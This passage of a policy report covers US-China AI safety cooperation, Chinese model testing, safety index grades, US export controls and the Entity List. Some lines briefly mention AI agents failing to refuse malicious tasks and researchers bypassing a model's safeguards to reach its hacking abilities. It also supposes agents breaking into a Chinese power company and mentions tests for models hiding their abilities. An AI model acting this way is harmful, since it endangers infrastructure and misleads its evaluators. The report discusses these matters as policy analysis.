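CAICT published detailed scores for the two high-risk models without naming them. The totals show that at least five of Alibaba's nine models were rated medium or high risk, because 11 of the 15 models received one of those grades and only six of the 15 came from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The totals don't support a similar conclusion about DeepSeek or Z.ai.

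Most of CAICT's results are anonymous in this way. It reported, for example, that attempts to make a Chinese reasoning model misbehave had raised its rate of harmful output by 200 per cent, but it didn't name the model. One exception was a joint test with Ant Group, which found sensitive content in 6 per cent of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part, and their engineers may still learn from their own scores. But customers can't use anonymous results to avoid a dangerous model, nor can foreign rivals use them to check whether DeepSeek or Alibaba has kept its promises.

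The AIIA unveiled a broader version, AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, in February 2026. According to Concordia AI, it adds tests for frontier risks such as deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests for AI agents and for industries such as energy and finance. This is the clearest sign that CAICT wants to examine catastrophic risks as well as false or politically sensitive answers.

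CAICT's actual testing is less impressive. Its first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. The agents seldom produced harmful text, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI found no clear date for a full set of frontier tests. CAICT planned to test registered models in June and July, then issue certificates and publish results. A certificate would at least link a named company to a result, though companies with bad results have little reason to publicize them.

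### How an outside panel graded both sides

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of Chinese and Western companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a questionnaire, and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.0.

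| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |
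| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The three American leaders scored well above the other companies, but the rest of the ranking doesn't divide neatly by country. Z.ai and Alibaba scored above xAI, and Mistral came last even though it operates under the EU's AI rules.

The Chinese companies' grades also vary by subject. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, which include safety benchmarks, privacy and the watermarking of AI output. All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders can check them. This is consistent with the AIIA Commitments, which call for tests in fields such as medicine and finance but don't mention weapons.

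None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework by 3 June 2026, the cutoff for evidence. This was a weakness for Alibaba and DeepSeek but not a broken promise, since neither had signed the Seoul Commitments. Z.ai had signed them, and its framework was more than a year late. Elmgren and colleagues had already written in 2025 that none of the Chinese signers, which would include MiniMax and 01.AI, had met their commitments. The institute also told Mistral, another Seoul signer, to publish a full framework. The most detailed Chinese framework came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2025.

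The reviewers particularly criticized the Chinese companies for leaving extreme risks to the government, which they called "complete passivity". They thought the companies' ratings owed more to Chinese regulation than to their own efforts. They praised Z.ai for being more open than its Chinese peers and having some procedures for responding to incidents, and Alibaba for disclosing more than others about its models' tendency to misbehave.

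The index has a Western tilt. Its indicators for voluntary commitments include the Seoul text, the EU's code of practice and the G7's reporting scheme, but not the AIIA Commitments, so a company gets no credit for signing the main Chinese pledge. Companies get credit for answering the institute's questionnaire, which Z.ai did but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. A company that tests carefully but publishes little will therefore score badly.

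This can explain only part of the gap. One of the seven reviewers was Zeng Yi, a leader of CnAISDA, so the panel included a Chinese view. xAI and Mistral also skipped the questionnaire and received failing grades. And a safety framework is of little use to outsiders unless the company publishes it, which is why the Seoul signers promised to publish theirs. The exact order matters less. The seven reviewers chose their own weights, so the hundredth of a point between Z.ai and Alibaba is meaningless.

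### Western companies and the promise to stop

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published safety frameworks, while Z.ai has not. But the Future of Life Institute found that all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to their red lines. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. The reviewers gave Anthropic the best grade of any company for its framework, but criticised it for retreating from its pause commitments in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

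The frameworks have other weaknesses. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal group that advises on safety. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which body could halt a release without top executives' approval. xAI had published thresholds but no procedure linking them to release decisions, so a model that crossed one could still be released. The five American companies in the index updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, so some of this progress may be due more to the law than to the promises made in Seoul.

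The stopping rule in the Seoul text includes no condition about competitors. A company that now says it will stop only when others stop has given up the most demanding part of that promise.

Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they supported the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But the institute noted that these offers depended on several companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on identical terms that each side could verify. There is a serious argument for such a condition, since a developer that stops alone may only lose its customers to a less careful rival. No company offered to go first, and the proposals didn't say what would trigger a pause or who would judge whether everyone had complied.

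Nobody can currently judge whether the promises have been kept. CAICT has access to Chinese companies, but an American developer would be very unlikely to stop work based on anonymous test results and disclosures that the companies wrote themselves. Chinese developers have as much reason to doubt their American rivals, several of which have already weakened the promise they would be asking others to trust.

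## What may an American developer legally share with a Chinese one?

An American developer may share anything it has published with a Chinese one, and it can probably share much of its unpublished safety information too. No US export rule bans conversations with Chinese AI companies as such. But the rules are vague about confidential technical detail, such as how a test works or why a safeguard failed, and the companies would have to exchange some of that detail to check each other's promises. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government applied these rules to AI models in a way it never had before.

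### What a company lawyer would check

The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commercial goods, software and technology, including those with military uses. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. *Part 734* of the EAR defines their scope.

Suppose an engineer at an American laboratory finds a way around the refusals of several models, including a Chinese one, and wants to tell the Chinese developer. The EAR cover that information only if it is "technology" or "software." The statute behind them, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The fact that two models share a weakness probably doesn't meet that definition,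 but step-by-step instructions for reproducing the attack might. Calling from a London office wouldn't avoid the EAR, since § 734.3 covers items of US origin anywhere in the world.

The lawyer would then check whether the information is public. Under § 734.7, technology and software fall outside the EAR once someone has made them available to the public without limits on passing them on, for example by posting them on an open website or handing them out at a conference that interested members of the public can attend. The exclusion also lets a researcher who intends to publish send a manuscript, data set or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, the organisers of an open conference or "researchers conducting fundamental research". An American laboratory could therefore show a Chinese co-author a safety paper before it appears, as long as the laboratory intends to publish it.

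A related exclusion in § 734.8 covers fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. The researchers must not have accepted any secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. The work counts even if no journal accepts it, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, and companies can use the exclusion as well as universities. But if a company decides to keep a result secret, it becomes subject to the EAR. Frontier developers keep much of their work secret, so a lot of their internal safety research would not qualify.

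These exclusions make the more careful way of disclosing an attack harder to defend legally. If the engineer sends a description of the attack privately to the one company that can fix the problem, it may be subject to the EAR, whereas the same description falls outside the EAR if the engineer posts it on a public website, where criminals can read it.

If no exclusion applies, the lawyer looks for the information on the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled item a classification number. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is called EAR99. Companies can send most EAR99 items to China without a licence. If they are unsure, they can ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion.

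Sharing even EAR99 information with a company on the Entity List, the department's list of restricted foreign organisations, generally requires a licence. A 2025 BIS rule would extend such restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

The purpose also matters, because § 734.5 covers certain activities by Americans anywhere that relate to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or to foreign military intelligence. This rule concerns what people do, so a lawyer would consider it regardless of how the information is classified.

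### Deemed exports

Under § 734.13, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. Talking about the technology can count as a release, as can letting a visitor inspect something that reveals it. If an engineer explains a controlled technique to someone from DeepSeek over lunch in San Francisco, the law treats it much like emailing the technique to Hangzhou.

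The same rule applies to a laboratory's own staff. A person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency determines their nationality under the rule, so a researcher born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, while a Chinese citizen on an American work visa usually counts as Chinese. Green-card holders are not foreign persons under the rules, so talking to them is not an export. A 2001 edition of the regulations already exempted permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees. A parallel rule covers offices abroad, so showing controlled technology to a Chinese employee in London can be a "deemed reexport" to China.

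This has little effect on ordinary safety work, because most EAR99 information needs no licence for China. It becomes a serious problem when the government requires a licence for the model itself, because the laboratory must then keep foreign employees away from its own product or apply for permission. This happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

### Controls on model weights

BIS placed export controls on model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. A new classification, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Companies would need a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would presume against granting one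 unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partner countries.

The rule did not cover open weights, whatever the size of the model. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model. For example, if matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt, even though it was over the basic threshold. Each stronger open release could therefore have exempted more closed models.

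A closed model built on an open one came under the rule only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. For a model with 4 × 10^26 operations in total, the threshold would have been 10^26.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) would not have required American laboratories to exclude their Chinese staff, because it exempted deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States and the partner countries. But it did cover weights that a developer abroad had produced with controlled advanced chips. On its face, this included a sufficiently large closed model that a Chinese company had trained on restricted Nvidia hardware.

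Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would repeal the rule, not enforce it in the meantime, and issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The repeal took another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about a rule that had not yet been repealed. BIS sent a new rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

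BIS removed the classification, 4E091, along with other provisions on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes the 2025 rule as never enforced.

No export classification now specifically covers AI model weights, but an American company can't assume that it may send closed weights to China. Unpublished weights remain subject to the EAR if they count as software or technology, and another classification might cover them. The restrictions on recipients and uses still apply, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter.

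### The June 2026 order

Commerce used such a letter against Anthropic within days of the public release of Claude Fable 5. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a limited group. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had given the government a preview before the release. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before launch, but expressly created no licensing requirement.

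An American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way to bypass the model's safeguards and use its full hacking abilities, Mayer Brown wrote, citing public reports. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. The department uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce had used them fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

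This letter was much broader. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer wrote that the company had 90 minutes to comply. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reported the threat of prosecution. The Chinese news site ifeng, relaying Bloomberg's account of the letter, said Lutnick had not explained why the restrictions were necessary.

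Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The company called the weakness narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Two days later, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

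On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The partners included American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department ended the whole order on 30 June after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality.

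### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. The 2018 statute lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

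Neither provision is likely to extend that far. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. To count as technology, a model must be necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one in his letter.

The letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains BIS's earlier reasoning that foreigners can use software on an American server without an export taking place, provided they can't download it and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security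 Act, would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS doesn't already have that power.

Mayer Brown accepted that the model's reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. That concern could justify blocking users in China and Russia, but it is much harder to see how it justified blocking a lawyer in Canada. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with Canadian employees, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic negotiated instead, and the order ended while the lawsuit was still pending. The objection about remote access seems the strongest, because it rests on the bureau's own advice.

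### Other companies and later rules

At about the same time, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. OpenAI began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. This was a request rather than a licence requirement, though HSF Kramer questioned how voluntary such cooperation could be after what had happened to Anthropic. No similar letter to another model developer has become public, but the department doesn't publish these letters, so Anthropic's may not have been the only one.

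The rule of November 2026 tightened controls on computing power but not on access to models. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to firms headquartered in China. The limit equals roughly 760 high-end chips, based on Perkins Coie's conversion for the 2025 rule. A Chinese researcher who types questions into an American model is not renting a data centre in this sense. Wiley concluded that BIS had narrowed its old position on remote access but had not abandoned it.

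The November rule also shows how quickly the law can change. Commerce skipped much of the normal process by issuing it as an "interim final" rule (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule took effect three days after BIS announced it, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

### Eight exchanges with a Chinese laboratory

The table applies these rules to things an American developer might want to share, assuming that the Chinese laboratory is not on the Entity List and that the exchange has no link to weapons or military intelligence. It covers only export law; competition law raises separate issues. A further exclusion covers some work on published standards.

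| Exchange | Main rule | Likely answer | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper | Published information is outside the EAR (§ 734.7) | Lawful | Follow-up answers may go beyond what the paper contains |
| Open weights | Published software is outside the EAR (§ 734.7) | Lawful | The model's licence may limit redistribution; private technical help is a separate matter |
| Unpublished test method for biological risk | Outside the EAR if it is fundamental research that the company intends to publish (§ 734.8); otherwise the classification decides | General procedure probably lawful; correct answers may need a licence | Where the test method ends and controlled biology begins |
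| Red-team finding | Subject to the EAR only if it is technology or software (§ 734.3) | A general description is probably lawful | Detailed instructions or working attack code may have a stricter classification |
| Access to a closed model | BIS opinions treat remote use without code as no export | Probably lawful without a licence | Commerce took the opposite view in June 2026 and could do so again |
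| Closed weights | Unpublished, so probably subject to the EAR; 4E091 no longer exists | Unsafe to send without a ruling from BIS | No settled classification |
| Incident notice | Information that is not technology is outside the EAR (§ 734.3) | Lawful if it covers only what happened, when and to which systems | An explanation of the cause may contain technology |
| Talk under Chatham House rules | Speech can release technology (§ 734.15) | Lawful for public or general information | Unplanned answers; a private meeting is not publication |

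The biological test is easier to judge if its design is considered separately from its questions and answers. To find out whether a model helps beginners grow a pathogen, a company has to decide how many people take part, how long they get and how to score them. It also needs the correct answers, which may amount to instructions for handling a dangerous organism. The company could share the design and let the Chinese laboratory write its own questions with local biologists. It would struggle to rely on the fundamental research exclusion for the questions themselves, because publishing them could help an attacker and would spoil the test if future models trained on the answers.

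Under the Chatham House Rule, people at a meeting may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This can spare a speaker embarrassment, but export law still applies, because it depends on what information is shared and who receives it. An invitation-only workshop isn't open to the interested public, so speaking there does not count as publishing the information. A cautious speaker could post the slides on a public website the night before and then discuss only what is on them.

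The incident notice is the most urgent case and one of the easiest. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese electricity company, the American company would first need to say that the attack was an accident, when it began and which servers it came from. None of that is likely to count as technology. The legal risk would grow when the Chinese company's engineers asked how the agents got out.

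### Why companies avoid talks that are probably lawful

A company's lawyer has reason to refuse a call with a Chinese developer even when the call is probably lawful. The benefits of a successful call are spread across the whole industry and much of the public, but the company alone faces civil or criminal penalties if a prosecutor later decides that an engineer released controlled technology. The lawyer can avoid this risk by refusing, and nobody will know what the call might have prevented.

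A conversation is also harder to clear than a document. A lawyer can read a paper line by line before it goes out, but the useful part of a technical discussion often comes in reply to an unexpected question. The engineer then has to judge on the spot whether the answer is public, proprietary or controlled, and most engineers would sensibly say less than the law allows.

The events of 2025 and 2026 made legal advice less reliable. For 18 months, companies had to work around a rule that the government had disowned but not removed. During that time, a private letter overrode, with 90 minutes' notice, a position BIS had held since 2009. A lawyer who approved a foreign partner's access on the morning of 12 June would have been wrong by that night, even after reading every published rule correctly.

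Developers also depend on the department's goodwill. HSF Kramer concluded from Anthropic's case that cooperating with the government may bring faster and better results than going to court. A company that wants officials to clear its next model quickly has good reason not to risk a dispute over export law by contacting DeepSeek, even if it would win in court.

This argument rests on incentives, and the number of conversations the law has prevented is hard to measure. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a developer that never wanted to talk to its rivals can use export law as an excuse.

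The government could remove much of the doubt with little effort. Just Security urged Commerce to publish guidance on the threat it saw in Anthropic's models and the steps that would resolve it. Mayer Brown suggested a temporary public classification with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models concern the government. Neither proposal was about talks with Chinese laboratories, but BIS could take the same approach to them by publishing a short opinion that basic incident notices fall outside the EAR. Company lawyers could then rely on that opinion when the next accident happens.

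## What changes when the US puts a Chinese developer on its Entity List?

An American company may still talk to a Chinese developer on the Entity List, read its papers and download its models. But it needs a licence to send that developer any goods, software or technology that the listing covers, and the Commerce Department usually refuses. This stops the company from sending much of the confidential safety detail it could otherwise share. Z.ai, the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul Commitments in May 2024, has been on the list since January 2025, when it was still called Zhipu.

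### How a company gets on the list

The Commerce Department first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). A company can be listed without having broken an export rule or handled American goods.

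A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides each case. It needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has taken part in such activities or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to the notice that added Zhipu (Federal Register, 2025). The government doesn't have to consult anyone first, and Zhipu's restrictions took effect on the day the notice appeared.

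A company that wants to leave the list must apply in writing, in English and with evidence. The committee has 30 days to review the request, and the company can't appeal the decision to BIS. BIS may remove a company that has stopped the activities that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume them, or that no longer poses a significant risk. Neither test is about how carefully the company checks its AI models.

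### What American companies may still do

Most unpublished safety information that counts as technology is probably EAR99, the category that companies can usually send to China without a licence. Once a developer is listed, companies need a licence to send it this information. Zhipu's entry covers "all items subject to the EAR", Commerce presumes it will deny any application, and BIS allows almost none of the usual licence exceptions.

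| Exchange | Chinese developer off the list | Developer listed on Zhipu's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation about published work | Lawful | Lawful |
| Incident notice that contains no technology | Lawful | Lawful |
| Unpublished test software or technical notes classed as EAR99 | Usually no licence | Licence required, probably refused |
| Joint research intended for publication | Results fall outside the EAR | The same, but unpublished input data may need a licence |
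| Explaining unpublished EAR99 technology to an employee visiting the US | Usually no licence | May need a deemed export licence |
| Buying the developer's services or downloading its models | Lawful under the EAR | Lawful under the EAR, but BIS advises extra checks |

Suppose an American laboratory has written software that checks whether a model hides its abilities during tests. If the software is EAR99, the laboratory could probably email it to Moonshot without a licence, but it would need one to email it to Z.ai. The laboratory would not need a licence if it published the software.

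The restrictions apply to the organisations named on the list. They don't automatically cover a separate subsidiary, as long as it isn't acting as a front, and they don't extend to a parent company unless the entry says so. An American company may hire a former employee of a listed organisation after extra checks.

### The Treasury and Pentagon lists

People often confuse the Entity List with two other lists. One is the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which is much harsher. *Program and Events FAQ* (2025), a university guide for event organisers, explains that the government freezes the assets of the people and companies on it, and that Americans generally may not deal with them without a licence. If the Treasury put Z.ai on that list, an American company would need legal advice even before paying to use its models.

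The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and does not create an export licensing requirement. *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026) reported that the Pentagon added Alibaba to the list in June 2026. The listing damaged Alibaba's reputation in the United States, but it didn't stop an American developer from sending the company an unpublished safety test.

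### Zhipu's listing

The Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its affiliates on 16 January 2025, less than eight months after the company signed in Seoul. The official reason, given in one sentence, is that the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The notice does not name a military customer, project or product.

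Zhipu had replied the night before that the decision "lacks factual basis" and would not materially affect its business, because it had its own core technology for large models, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*. It also promised to keep taking part in global AI competition while "adhering to the highest safety standards". Outsiders can't settle the dispute about military work from these statements, because the accusation is only one sentence long and the denial is general.

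Geopolitechs added that Zhipu had received a "Footnote 4" designation, which would extend the licence requirement to more foreign-made products. The entries in the Federal Register contain no such footnote.

Military work no longer distinguishes Chinese developers from American ones. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026 and were seeking defence partnerships. But US export law treats this work differently depending on which country's armed forces benefit.

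Z.ai has had documented contact with foreign safety organisations since then. It answered the 34 questions in the institute's questionnaire for the safety index: 16 on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on internal use of its models and nine on its safety practices and teams. The reviewers nevertheless found no clear whistleblowing channel, and the company's overall grade fell from D to D-.

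Neither CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 nor Hugging Face's use of a Z.ai model required the company's help. In all three cases, useful information or software went from Z.ai to people abroad, which the Entity List permits. An American laboratory would need a licence to send confidential test methods to Z.ai.

Z.ai missed the deadline for its safety framework, which fell less than a month after the listing. The listing is a poor excuse, because Z.ai didn't need an American licence to publish a document. MiniMax and 01.AI, which the January notice did not mention, also failed to publish their frameworks.

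### Other Chinese AI organisations

Zhipu was the first Chinese company known mainly for large language models to be put on the list, but Commerce had been listing Chinese AI companies for years. It added SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek in October 2019 over the surveillance and repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Huawei was added the same year, according to BusinessWorld. At least five of the 17 original signers of the AIIA Commitments are on the Entity List. In March 2025, Commerce added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, so listing affects contact with China's safety network as well as with Chinese companies.

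The committee approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025, but Commerce held off on listing it and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report relayed in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also quoted the foreign ministry's complaint that Washington was stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies. The delay suggests that diplomacy influences the list as well as security. A lawyer who checks the list can't tell which companies the committee has already approved adding.

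In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Apex Enterprise Solutions to the list. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes the company as an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. At the same time, Commerce listed six companies linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation over Nvidia chips that may have reached China.

The US said it listed the seven companies because of a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips. It didn't say in the notice that any had done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) pointed out. Alibaba said that Apex had never transferred advanced chips covered by US export controls and that it would take legal action, according to Caixin's *美国将Megaspeed等东南亚公司加入出口管制黑名单 其中一家与阿里关联* (2026). The listing doesn't cover Alibaba itself, so the rules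 for sending safety information to its Qwen team in China stayed the same.

### Why people avoid lawful contact

BIS permits dealings with listed companies, but it says that transactions "of any nature" with them carry a "Red Flag" and recommends caution. For a company lawyer, a red flag means finding out who will receive the information, whether any of it is controlled and where it might go next, and then recording the answers.

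The day after Zhipu's listing, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted damage to business confidence and cooperation. Cooperation could suffer if, for example, the organiser of a university workshop has to clear a Zhipu speaker with the export control office. A speaker from Moonshot would raise fewer questions, so an organiser with a week left to settle the programme may invite Moonshot instead. Zhipu would never receive a refusal, and nobody outside the university would know that the listing had affected the choice.

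Even a clear fall in Z.ai's foreign contacts after January 2025 would be hard to attribute to the Entity List, because US-China relations were changing at the same time. The questionnaire shows that contact remained possible, although it carried much less legal risk for the American side than a technical discussion would.

Checking Chinese companies would become harder if BIS reinstated its suspended rule on companies at least half owned by listed ones. The law firm ArentFox Schiff warned in *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* that exporters could no longer rely on the government's combined screening list and would have to check for such ownership separately. A large company can pay for that work, but a small safety group would probably find it easier to avoid Chinese companies with complicated ownership.

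### The request to take companies off the list

Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese participants at WAIC in July 2026 requested removal from American lists more often than any other goodwill gesture. They said it would require little of Washington and be highly symbolic for Beijing. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against their own designations. Huawei was not part of the request because it had accepted that its status was permanent.

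The finding comes from private conversations in Shanghai, and the article doesn't include the number of people who made the request. The finding also covers several kinds of list. At the time of the conference, Alibaba's recent grievance was its place on the Pentagon's list. Removal from that list would not change what American developers could send Alibaba.

BIS says that removal from the Entity List lifts only the extra requirements that came with the listing. Controls based on product type or destination country remain, so Z.ai would still face the restrictions on advanced chips for China. It would regain easier access to ordinary American software, equipment and unpublished technical information. Sceptics object that delisting gives China real capability in return for goodwill, and some of this access could help Z.ai build better models. But it would also cover much of the safety information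 that American laboratories might want to send.

Graylin and colleagues favoured a conditional trial with a few companies in less sensitive fields, arguing that the United States could reverse it. The voting rules would allow this, since a majority could put a company back on the list. Starting the trial would be harder, because a single department could block each removal. Z.ai would be a difficult first candidate because the committee listed it for military work. But if the United States removed a company in return for a published safety framework and outside testing, foreign developers would have something they could check.

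### Do chip controls leave less computing power for safety?

Chinese developers at WAIC also complained more broadly about American limits on advanced chips. Several argued that if the US government cared about safety, it would allow them more computing power, because companies short of resources are more likely to cut corners.

The chip shortage is real. People who work with Huawei's AI chips described them as about two generations behind the best international ones, and engineers spend a lot of time adapting models to run on Huawei's. Chinese developers still train their leading models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which they access through partners abroad.

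However, most testing uses very little computing power compared with training. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations for each token (a word or part of a word), and running it takes about 2N. Training on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6N × 10^13 operations. A test with 10,000 questions and 10,000 tokens per question takes about 2N × 10^8, or 1/300,000 as many. A thousand tests of that size would use about a third of one per cent of the computing power used in training.

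Some safety work takes more computing power. A developer may need to retrain a model to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. Screening every user's request uses computing power continuously, and uses more as the number of customers grows. A company already turning customers away for lack of computing power might well cut this screening. Adapting models to Huawei's chips also takes up engineers who could otherwise work on safety.

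Some companies' behaviour suggests that a lack of chips is not the main obstacle to safety work. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro only months after the company had to turn subscribers away because it was short of computing power. xAI and Mistral both received failing grades for safety, although they can buy American chips much more freely than Chinese developers can. Graylin and colleagues found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as complying with government rules. If that is right, the laboratories would probably use most of any extra chips to train larger models and serve more customers.

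Supporters of the controls also reply that the policy is meant to slow Chinese developers down. With more chips, the developers would build stronger models sooner, and they might release the weights before anyone knew how to make the models safe. Graylin and colleagues cited projections in Congress that China would make chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 by 2028, which suggests that the controls are causing some delay. They also judged that the controls were damaging trust and that tightening them further would achieve less, because Chinese companies had learned to work around them.

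The United States could offer a listed developer chips for safety testing only, but it would struggle to enforce that condition because the developer could use the same chips to train its next model.

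## What limits does China place on its companies' foreign contacts?

No published Chinese law forbids a company from discussing AI safety with a foreign rival, and Chinese developers can still publish papers and sell access to their models abroad. The limits mainly affect people and unpublished material. A Chinese researcher who finds an undisclosed software flaw may not tell anyone abroad except the product's maker. A company must register certain transfers of AI technology before making them. Since 2026, leading AI founders and engineers have reportedly needed official approval to leave the country.

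### Secrets, espionage and data

The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, protects information about national security and interests once officials have classified it through a legal procedure. This can include information about science and technology. An AI company's state secrets would most likely come from government work, such as tests of a model it built for a ministry. A finding about a public chatbot is not a state secret unless officials have classified it.

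The scope of the Counter-Espionage Law is harder to determine. Since a revision in 2023, article 4 has applied to state secrets, intelligence and other documents or data that concern national security and interests. Handing these over illegally can count as espionage even if the recipient is a foreign organisation with no link to a spy agency. If Alibaba found that one of its Qwen models could break into the control software of Chinese power stations, Anthropic would want to know, because its own models might soon be able to do the same. But an investigator could easily argue that the result concerned national security, and Alibaba's lawyers would have no list of covered information to check it against.

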